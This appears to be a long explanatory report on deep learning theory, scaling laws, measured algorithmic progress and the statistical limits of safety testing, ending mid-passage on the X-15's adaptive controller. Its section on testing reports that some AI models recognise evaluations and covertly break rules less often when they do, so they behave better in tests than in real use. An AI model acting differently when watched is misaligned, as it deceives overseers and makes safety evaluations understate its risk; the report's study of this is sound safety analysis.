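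Comparisons with published results can reflect other differences between the training runs, so a better test is whether the best learning rate stays the same as models grow. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* found that it did in most of the cases tested, but not all. The argument about width doesn't automatically cover networks with more layers or longer training runs, and later papers in the series had to extend it to depth. Simon and colleagues count the transfer of settings from small to large models among the few ways theory already helps practitioners.

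μP is derived for infinitely wide networks. Real networks have finite width, but this matters little in practice because the approximation improves as networks get wider, and developers can check it with little compute on a few small models before they rely on it.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are only empirical, but they led developers to build very large language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many transformers, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss fell along smooth power laws as they increased the model size, the data or the computation, while the shape of the network hardly affected it. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent.

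A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to spend it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

C = 6ND

arithmetic operations, so a model twice as large can see only half as much text for the same cost. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and estimated that both should grow at about C^0.50.

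The difference is large in practice. For ten times the computation, the advice was:

| | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times | 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10^0.50 ≈ 3.2 times | 10^0.50 ≈ 3.2 times |

If computation increases a thousandfold, the recommended model size increases about 155 times under Kaplan and colleagues' exponents and about 32 times under Hoffmann and colleagues'. Most developers had followed Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) had all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

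Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, it scored 65.1 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent for Gopher.

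This was only one pair of large models, and they differed in other ways. Chinchilla used a slightly different mix of text and a variant of Adam that gave better results. It was also trained on more text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. But the gap was wide and appeared on nearly every test, and the smaller training runs supported the same conclusion.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss, which helps to explain the result. With constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later re-estimated, it is

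L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The first term is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. These last two are about 0.05 and 0.13 for Gopher, and about 0.08 each for Chinchilla. Gopher's developers had used too much of their compute to make the model larger, when the extra loss from its size was already small.

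The constants in the original formula were wrong. They implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original lead authors confirmed. The corrected formula gives about 20. The advice still held because Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached it by two other methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that it also holds despite an ambiguity of up to 15 per cent in the models' parameter counts.

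Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2020 estimate to the way Kaplan's team had scheduled the learning rate. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, later found that most of the gap arose because Kaplan's team had not counted the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. These are a tiny part of a large model but a big part of a small one, and most of the team's models were small. When Pearce and Song left the same parameters out of Hoffmann's formula and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also reproduced the 2020 result, and traced part of the difference to the warm-up period, when the learning rate rises gradually, which had been too long for small models.

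Kaplan and colleagues were right that larger models would keep improving, and their curves gave developers the confidence to spend heavily on them. But they got one exponent wrong. It was measured on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and was then applied to models more than 100 times as large. Nobody could explain where the exponent came from, so nobody could tell that it would change with model size. Developers wasted a great deal of computation as a result, but because their scaling law gave a numerical prediction, one well-chosen experiment was enough to reveal the error.

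Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and that developers now train small models for much longer because they are cheaper to run. By the corrected formula, a model half of Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30 per cent more computation, but it would then need only half as much for each token it reads or writes. At about 2N operations per token, the smaller model would use less computation in total after handling about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a popular chatbot can easily exceed. Meta went much further in 2024, training the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

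## How much of AI's measured progress can be credited to theory?

Histories of single methods cannot show how much of AI's overall progress came from theory, because they rarely measure how much each method contributed. Several groups have tried to estimate how much different factors contributed to the progress of language models. None has measured theory's contribution directly, so the best available approach is to identify the largest factors and trace where they came from.

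### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Language models get better when developers spend more computation on them, and also when methods improve. To separate the two, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla, but let a model's size and data count for more the later it appeared:

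L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β, with N_eff = N e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D e^(h(Y − Y₀)).

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates g and h measure progress. If g is positive, a model from 2020 does as well as a larger one from 2015 with the same effective data.

Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They put the total saving between 2014 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. This total is very uncertain, because over nine years, halving every 14.3 months gives a saving of about 190-fold, while halving every 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold. They also note that they never directly observed a saving of even 10,000-fold in their data.

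Computation grew about a million-fold over the same period. Averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added (its Shapley value) gives computation 60 to 95 per cent of the credit and algorithms 5 to 40 per cent. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, larger models and more data account for 81 per cent of the improvement.

"Algorithms" here means all the progress that computation does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that economists cannot attribute to extra labour or capital. A new theorem would count towards it, but so would a lucky guess, a corrected bug or a cleaner set of web pages. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of data.

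In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho has since criticised his own paper. Its statistical model wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, and Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's best guess is a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. This estimate also covers the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

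Agreement between estimates gives little reason to trust them. Three well-known estimates imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that two of them concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

### Two changes behind most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold saving by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Together, all the tested changes reduced computation by only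 a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the gap grew. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach one level of loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. This happens when two designs follow power laws with different exponents. Suppose that, above an unavoidable minimum, the LSTM's loss is aC^(−p) and the transformer's is bC^(−q), where C is computation and q is larger than p. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's saving is

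k × C^(1 − p/q),

where k is a constant. If p were 80 per cent of q, the saving would grow as C^0.2. A million times more computation would then make it about 16 times larger, even if nobody invented anything in the meantime.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the computation that notable models used in 2023. Savings multiply, so they divided the credit by logarithms:

| Change | Saving | Share of the total |
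|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. It also depends on a very long extrapolation, since the largest network Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters. Ho, commenting on an earlier version of their work, counted five orders of magnitude between the experiments and the conclusion. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they admit that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed that gap.

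The transformer's contribution is particularly uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of computation. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, which Gundlach and colleagues incorrectly report as 60.

Neither group tested the effect of data separately. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two savings overlapped a good deal. The combined rate of 1.57 times a year comes to about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate savings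 would give 44 times.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) had already argued that data is important. But Patel and Han warn against dismissing the work on models, much of which made it possible to train very large models without the run failing. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models because these can also learn from low-quality text. Their result is good evidence about small models but only weak evidence about the largest.

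### Where the big changes came from

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, lets the network weigh every earlier token when it processes a new one. Engineers had already added attention to LSTM-type networks, but the transformer no longer read token by token, so graphics processors could work on a whole passage at once. Its designers supported it with operation counts, a short calculation about the size of random sums and a series of experiments. They had no theory for predicting that its loss would fall faster with scale than an LSTM's.

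Chinchilla's balance of model size and data came from an empirical law, and the gains from better data seem to have been empirical too. One newer filtering method, for example, trains a program to predict which text will improve a model's scores. Theory therefore gets little direct credit for the largest measured gains if it means only guarantees and mechanistic explanations. Counting empirical laws as theory would add the 16 per cent for Chinchilla, though part of that gain only reversed losses caused by an earlier law.

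This way of counting, however, leaves out some of theory's contributions. Gundlach and colleagues start with the LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed after a mathematical analysis had shown why earlier networks could not learn from distant words. Because their baseline already includes the LSTM, that analysis cannot count towards any later improvement, just as Maxwell's equations could not count towards a better military radio in the Pentagon's study. Gundlach and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for each type of model, so their results could not show the benefit of theory such as μP, which spares developers most of that tuning.

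### Computation and shared benchmarks

The best-known alternative to theory as an explanation for AI's progress is growth in computing power. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that take advantage of this growth beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. Chess programmers who tried to encode expert knowledge lost to those who relied on massive search, and he saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later holds back progress.

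Ho and colleagues' division of credit supports Sutton's argument, as does the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But Sutton criticized building knowledge of fields like chess or speech into AI systems, which is different from developing a theory of learning. Even someone who fully accepts his essay needs to know which general methods will make good use of more computation, and theory might help with that.

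The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits AI's progress to the way researchers work. When people share their data and code and compete on the same public tasks, anyone can build on a result almost immediately. He calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and argues that its arrival, rather than AI's achievements, was the real story of the decade. The quick change of opinion after AlexNet's win fits his account well. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that AI researchers can train systems directly on the measures they use to judge them. Medical researchers cannot do this with patients, so they depend more on understanding.

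Donoho's account explains how a field can find good methods without theory, a question the studies of computation leave open. It fits recent years less well. Leading developers' models have kept improving, even though the developers now publish so little that Epoch AI often does not know how much computation a model used. But the developers still compete on public benchmarks, and that competition may be the most important part of his account.

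### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues accept that organising around benchmarks produced much of the past decade's progress, but they expect a theory that resembles physics and predicts overall quantities, such as the loss, without tracking every weight. They call this theory learning mechanics and offer five kinds of evidence that it is emerging.

They begin with simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. A deep linear network only multiplies its inputs by one layer of weights after another. In the smallest example, each of two layers has a single weight w, and the correct output is s times the input. The network multiplies its input by a = w². With a loss of ½(s − a)² and very small steps, gradient descent gives

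da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where t is training time. If a starts at a small value a₀, it stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at s. It is halfway there at about t = ln(s/a₀)/(2s). With a₀ = 0.001, this takes about 1.0 units of time for a strong pattern with s = 4 and about 3.5 for a weak one with s = 1. Under suitable starting conditions, a larger linear network behaves like many of these small ones side by side, so it learns strong patterns almost completely before it makes visible progress on weak ones. Researchers have seen similar behaviour in realistic networks, which often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

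Simon and colleagues also point to limits of infinite size, where networks become easier to analyse. Very wide networks behave in one of two ways, depending on how the last layer's starting weights shrink as width grows. If they shrink with the square root of the width, the other weights barely move during training, and theorists can solve the equations, but the network learns no new features. If they shrink in proportion to the width, the other weights have to move further and the network learns features. The theory behind μP grew out of this discovery.

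The next kind of evidence is simple empirical laws. They include scaling laws, the tendency of curvature to settle near 2/η, and "neural collapse". In neural collapse, an image classifier's internal representations of the images in each category cluster tightly around their average late in training, and the category averages end up equally far apart. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises a common loss when training slightly penalises large weights.

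Theorists have also learned how some training settings interact. In ordinary gradient descent on mini-batches, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves the course of training nearly unchanged, as long as the network sees the same number of examples. For methods like Adam, the learning rate should instead grow in proportion to the square root of the batch size. A developer who moves from batches of 256 to batches of 1,024 should therefore multiply the learning rate by four with ordinary gradient descent and by two with Adam.

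Finally, different networks often arrive at similar results. Diffusion models with quite different designs produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, although recent work shows that this depends on how researchers measure similarity. If many systems behave alike, a simple explanation is more likely to exist.

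This is good evidence that parts of deep learning follow regular laws, but weaker evidence that theory drives progress. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays "little role" in everyday practice. Besides scaling laws and the transfer of settings, their examples of practical benefit are some new optimisers and a way to trace a model's outputs to its training data. One of those optimisers is Muon, which Millidge said in 2025 was starting to replace the standard version of Adam.

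### Objections and critics

Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that researchers can now test ideas quickly on real systems, and that major sciences usually took decades too. They agree that a full account of large language models is a long way off, but think theories of the building blocks can be useful sooner. Other critics say that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour. Simon and colleagues compare the study of such behaviour to psychology, mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own subject to physics, and expect to need all three. Others want a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues reply that both are necessary.

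*Quick paper review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises Simon and colleagues' paper as an overview but finds its case for the theory's usefulness weak. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained results that were already known. The reviewer considers μP the main exception, but thinks experiments or a simple toy model could have produced it. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with large language models. The reviewer also objects to the paper's title, because the proposed theory would not reveal what any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues leave that task to interpretability, so even a successful theory of learning mechanics would not give a regulator an explanation of one model's decisions.

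One commenter suggested instead that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about the best models, the important structure may be in the data. The reviewer replied that a theory of data might prove just as useless, and that generalisation also depends on the learning method, since a rock learns nothing from any data. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher who works on such theories and likes the proposal admits to never having found a satisfying theory of data.

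The same researcher suggests that a good test of a theory is whether it can predict the exponent of a scaling law before anyone measures it. Simon and colleagues also list this prediction among their open problems. The exponent is a single number that reflects the data, the design and the training method together, so a theory is unlikely to get it right repeatedly by luck. Nobody can yet predict it reliably in realistic settings.

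### Could AI supply the missing theory?

The last objection Simon and colleagues consider is that AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read. In the Alignment Forum copy of *Quick paper review*, the reviewer calls this their weakest answer, largely because of the doubts about present theory. The answer also rests on expectations and includes no example of an AI system that has advanced the theory of learning.

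AI systems can now write proofs in research-level mathematics. If a proof is in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check every step, and people only have to confirm that the theorem means what they think it means. A proof in ordinary prose still needs a careful human reader. A program like Lean would have caught the mistake in Adam's convergence proof, but even a correct proof for convex problems would not have shown whether Adam works on language models.

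Faster proofs would therefore remove only one obstacle. Theorists also lack a good mathematical description of natural text and images, and they lack simplified models that are close enough to real networks. A proof checker cannot judge whether a theorem's assumptions fit the world, so human or AI researchers would still have to test them by experiment.

AI may well speed up practice more than theory. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many improvements in data simply by trying them and measuring the results. If so, the gap between what works and what anyone can explain would widen. Theory has a better chance of competing where experiments are expensive. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a change that greatly helps large models may look modest, or even harmful, in small ones, so researchers might miss it unless they pay for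 a large training run. With a theory that could predict scaling exponents, they would know which changes were worth the money.

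## Why can testing alone not show that a system is safe enough?

The worst failures of a good system are rare, so measuring how often they happen takes a great deal of testing. To find out whether a system will kill people once in a billion hours, testers may have to watch it for billions of hours. The same simple statistics apply to aircraft software, cars and AI.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials don't affect one another. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

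(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

A tester wants to run enough trials that a system this bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This requires e^(−pn) to be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(20)/p, or about

3/p.

A tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure to claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below p. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 3,000 trials. If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials to make the same claim.

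A common target for aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met the target would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 100 copies at once would reduce this to about 3,400 years.

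*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applies the same calculation to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

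Measuring the death rate is harder still. To estimate it to within 20 per cent, researchers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer because they would have fewer fatal crashes. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

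Tests can show that a system is unsafe much faster than they can show that it is safe enough. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. They estimated that it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, a 1,000-mile test has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one crash.

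### The value of a clean record

Since few developers can run tests as long as the rule of three demands, Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much a shorter one is worth. They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who started with no opinion about its failure rate. For this observer, the chance that the program will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

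If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working perfectly for another 1,000. Its chance of working perfectly for another million hours is only about one in 1,000.

An observer who already had good reason to trust the program can be more confident. The general formula is

[(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ,

where a and b represent the observer's beliefs before the test. If a is 1, the observer starts by giving the program an even chance of lasting b hours, and ends by giving it an even chance of lasting another b + t₀. To expect a million hours after a test of 1,000, the observer must have expected 999,000 beforehand. Almost all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

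A developer's good record with earlier products does little to show that a new one is safe. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, an observer who started with no opinion of it should put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1/12, or about 8 per cent. Even this estimate assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

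### Debugging and backup programs

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which examined two ways engineers hoped to avoid such long tests. Butler and Finelli required a flight-control program to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission.

Engineers could fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix but on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and later ones appear less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a real command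 and control system, where almost 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

Engineers could also ask separate teams to write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

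A feasible test also cannot show that particular versions are independent enough. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. That is hundreds of times more often than if their failures were independent, but a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

Butler and Finelli also predicted that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless design and verification methods changed greatly. Airline travel has become safer since 1993, so their forecast looks too pessimistic for aviation. Their statistical argument doesn't depend on the forecast, because it is about what engineers could know in advance. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very reliable software could exist. American telephone switches had reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until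 a large outage in 1990, but the evidence for this came from years of use.

### How AI strains the assumptions

The rule of three assumes independent trials, realistic test conditions and a system that stays the same. AI developers often cannot rely on any of these assumptions.

A reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert it into a figure for another environment. People use general-purpose AI models in ways that testers never considered. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives an example from computer vision. Researchers often test image classifiers by making small artificial changes to the pixels, whereas rain and fog affect the images from an outdoor camera.

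AI systems also change often. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that engineers can become confident in a fix only by running the program for a long time afterwards. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights at once, so its developers can't easily argue that most of the system is unchanged. Strictly speaking, they should restart their count of failure-free operation after each update.

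Trials are less independent than they look. A million test questions that closely resemble one another provide much less evidence than a million varied ones. Copies of a model also share its faults. Participants in the workshop observed that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of cars that all make the same unsafe decision.

Attackers create a different problem because they choose inputs to make the system fail. If one prompt in a billion makes a model help with a crime, ordinary users may never type it, but an attacker can search for it and share it. The old failure rate is then a poor guide to how often the model will fail.

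Finally, some models can recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes how a model behaves. Later in 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence that it does. The models they studied were less likely to break rules covertly when their written reasoning showed that they recognised a test than when it did not. The situations were artificial, so the size of the effect in real use is unknown. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from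 real use. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate of its risk more precise, but the estimate will still be too low.

### A reason to extrapolate

Theory can justify conclusions about cases that engineers have not tested. Suppose engineers load a bridge with twice the weight of the heaviest traffic it will carry. They know from the theory of structures that a similar but lighter load will strain the bridge less, so one test covers many cases. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, the theory justifies strong beliefs before the test.

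Such reasoning is harder to apply to software. A small change in a program's input can produce a completely different output, and testers often have no quantity like weight that they can increase. Neural networks have a similar weakness. Researchers can make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels very slightly. Scaling laws do not solve the problem because they predict only averages. A mechanistic explanation would be more useful if it showed which conditions trigger a failure. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a written specification, could cover every case within its assumptions.

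But those assumptions may be wrong. Suppose that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a mission if its parts break only in expected ways, and that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a part will break in an unexpected way. A cautious engineer would assume that any unexpected break makes the system fail, which puts the total risk at about one in 1,000. This is still progress if engineers can estimate the one-in-1,000 figure by testing the parts.

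Engineers can also design the rest of a system to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection needed. By the rule of three, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 10,000, and a test of that length is feasible.

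### Evidence from driverless cars

Defenders of iterative deployment (releasing a system in steps and learning from what goes wrong) reply that real use can supply the missing evidence. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes how small risks early on may lead to larger gains later. Littlewood and Strigini also thought that a series of small improvements could gradually justify trust, provided each stayed in use long enough and engineers understood how the parts affected one another.

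Waymo's driverless taxis are the best test of this reply so far. The project began at Google in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by a team at Waymo, compared the cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The headline results below come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo also publishes running totals.

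| Source | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes |
| IIHS | about 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | about 271 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

Insurance claims provide similar evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which Waymo vehicles had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles.

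For serious injuries, the difference is too large to be luck. Waymo's 95 per cent reduction means about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had none, its record would fall just short of the 275 million miles they calculated were needed. Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show whether deaths alone are lower.

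Waymo's results also varied by city. IIHS found that its crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent above, though on a small sample. The cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026), so the results may not carry over to other roads. Waymo has also updated its software over the years, so the totals combine different versions and are good evidence about the current one only if it is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

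*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of human drivers. In one comparison, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. But about half of the driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car, so there were fewer people to injure. Among driverless crashes with passengers, the figure was 44 per cent. Including empty cars may exaggerate the reduction in injuries, but it can't explain why Waymo's cars crash less often.

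Staged use has worked well for common road injuries, at least at Waymo. Most crashes harm only a few people, someone usually notices the crash, and researchers know roughly how often human drivers crash. But companies do not have to publish their mileage, and most don't. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors and thought the current reporting system was inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

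### Harms that staged use does not cover

The argument for staged use does not hold when even one failure is unacceptable. Suppose a single failure could kill a million people. To keep the expected toll below one death a year, such failures would have to happen less than once in a million years. By the rule of three, showing this would take three million years of operation without a failure. Running 10,000 copies would reduce the wait to 300 years, but only if the copies failed independently. A shared fault or a bad update could affect them all on the same day.

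Staged use also depends on people noticing the harm. Real use can reveal failures that tests miss, and OpenAI described some in July 2026. But if a model gives slightly worse medical advice to some patients, the harm may be less obvious than a damaged car, and a security flaw the model writes into a program may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

Early stages may also lack the conditions that matter later. An attacker may ignore a system until it controls something valuable, and a model with few permissions has little chance to do serious damage. A good record in those stages is therefore little evidence of how the model will behave with access to a bank's payments or a power grid. Developers would need some other reason to expect the same behaviour there.

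## When have safety-critical fields insisted on theory first?

Safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or cause comparable harm, are much older than AI, and engineers have not always waited for a theory before using them. In 1942, physicists worked out how the first nuclear reactor would behave before they started it. A decade later, a British company put the first jet airliner into service without understanding how quickly its cabin would wear out. Regulators approve drugs on the evidence of trials, even when nobody can explain how the drugs work.

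### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968 and reached 6.7 times the speed of sound and altitudes above 350,000 feet. Its control surfaces had a strong effect in thick air but almost none in the thin air at the top of a flight. An automatic controller's gain is how far it moves the surfaces to correct a given error, so the gain had to change during each flight. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gain. The third had the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that adjusted the gain itself.

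NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 control system raised the gain until the aircraft was on the verge of oscillating, and lowered it if the oscillations grew past a set size. This kept the aircraft's response to the pilot's stick nearly the same throughout the flight, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data.

A high gain is dangerous if conditions change faster than the controller adapts. Suppose a much simpler controller makes one correction at a time with gain K, and b measures how strongly the control surfaces act on the aircraft. Each correction multiplies the error by (1 − Kb), as in gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, so the error grows if Kb is above 2. If b is 0.01 in thin air, a gain of 100 removes the error in one step. If the aircraft then falls into air ten times as dense with the same gain, Kb is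 10, and each correction reverses the error and makes it nine times as large.

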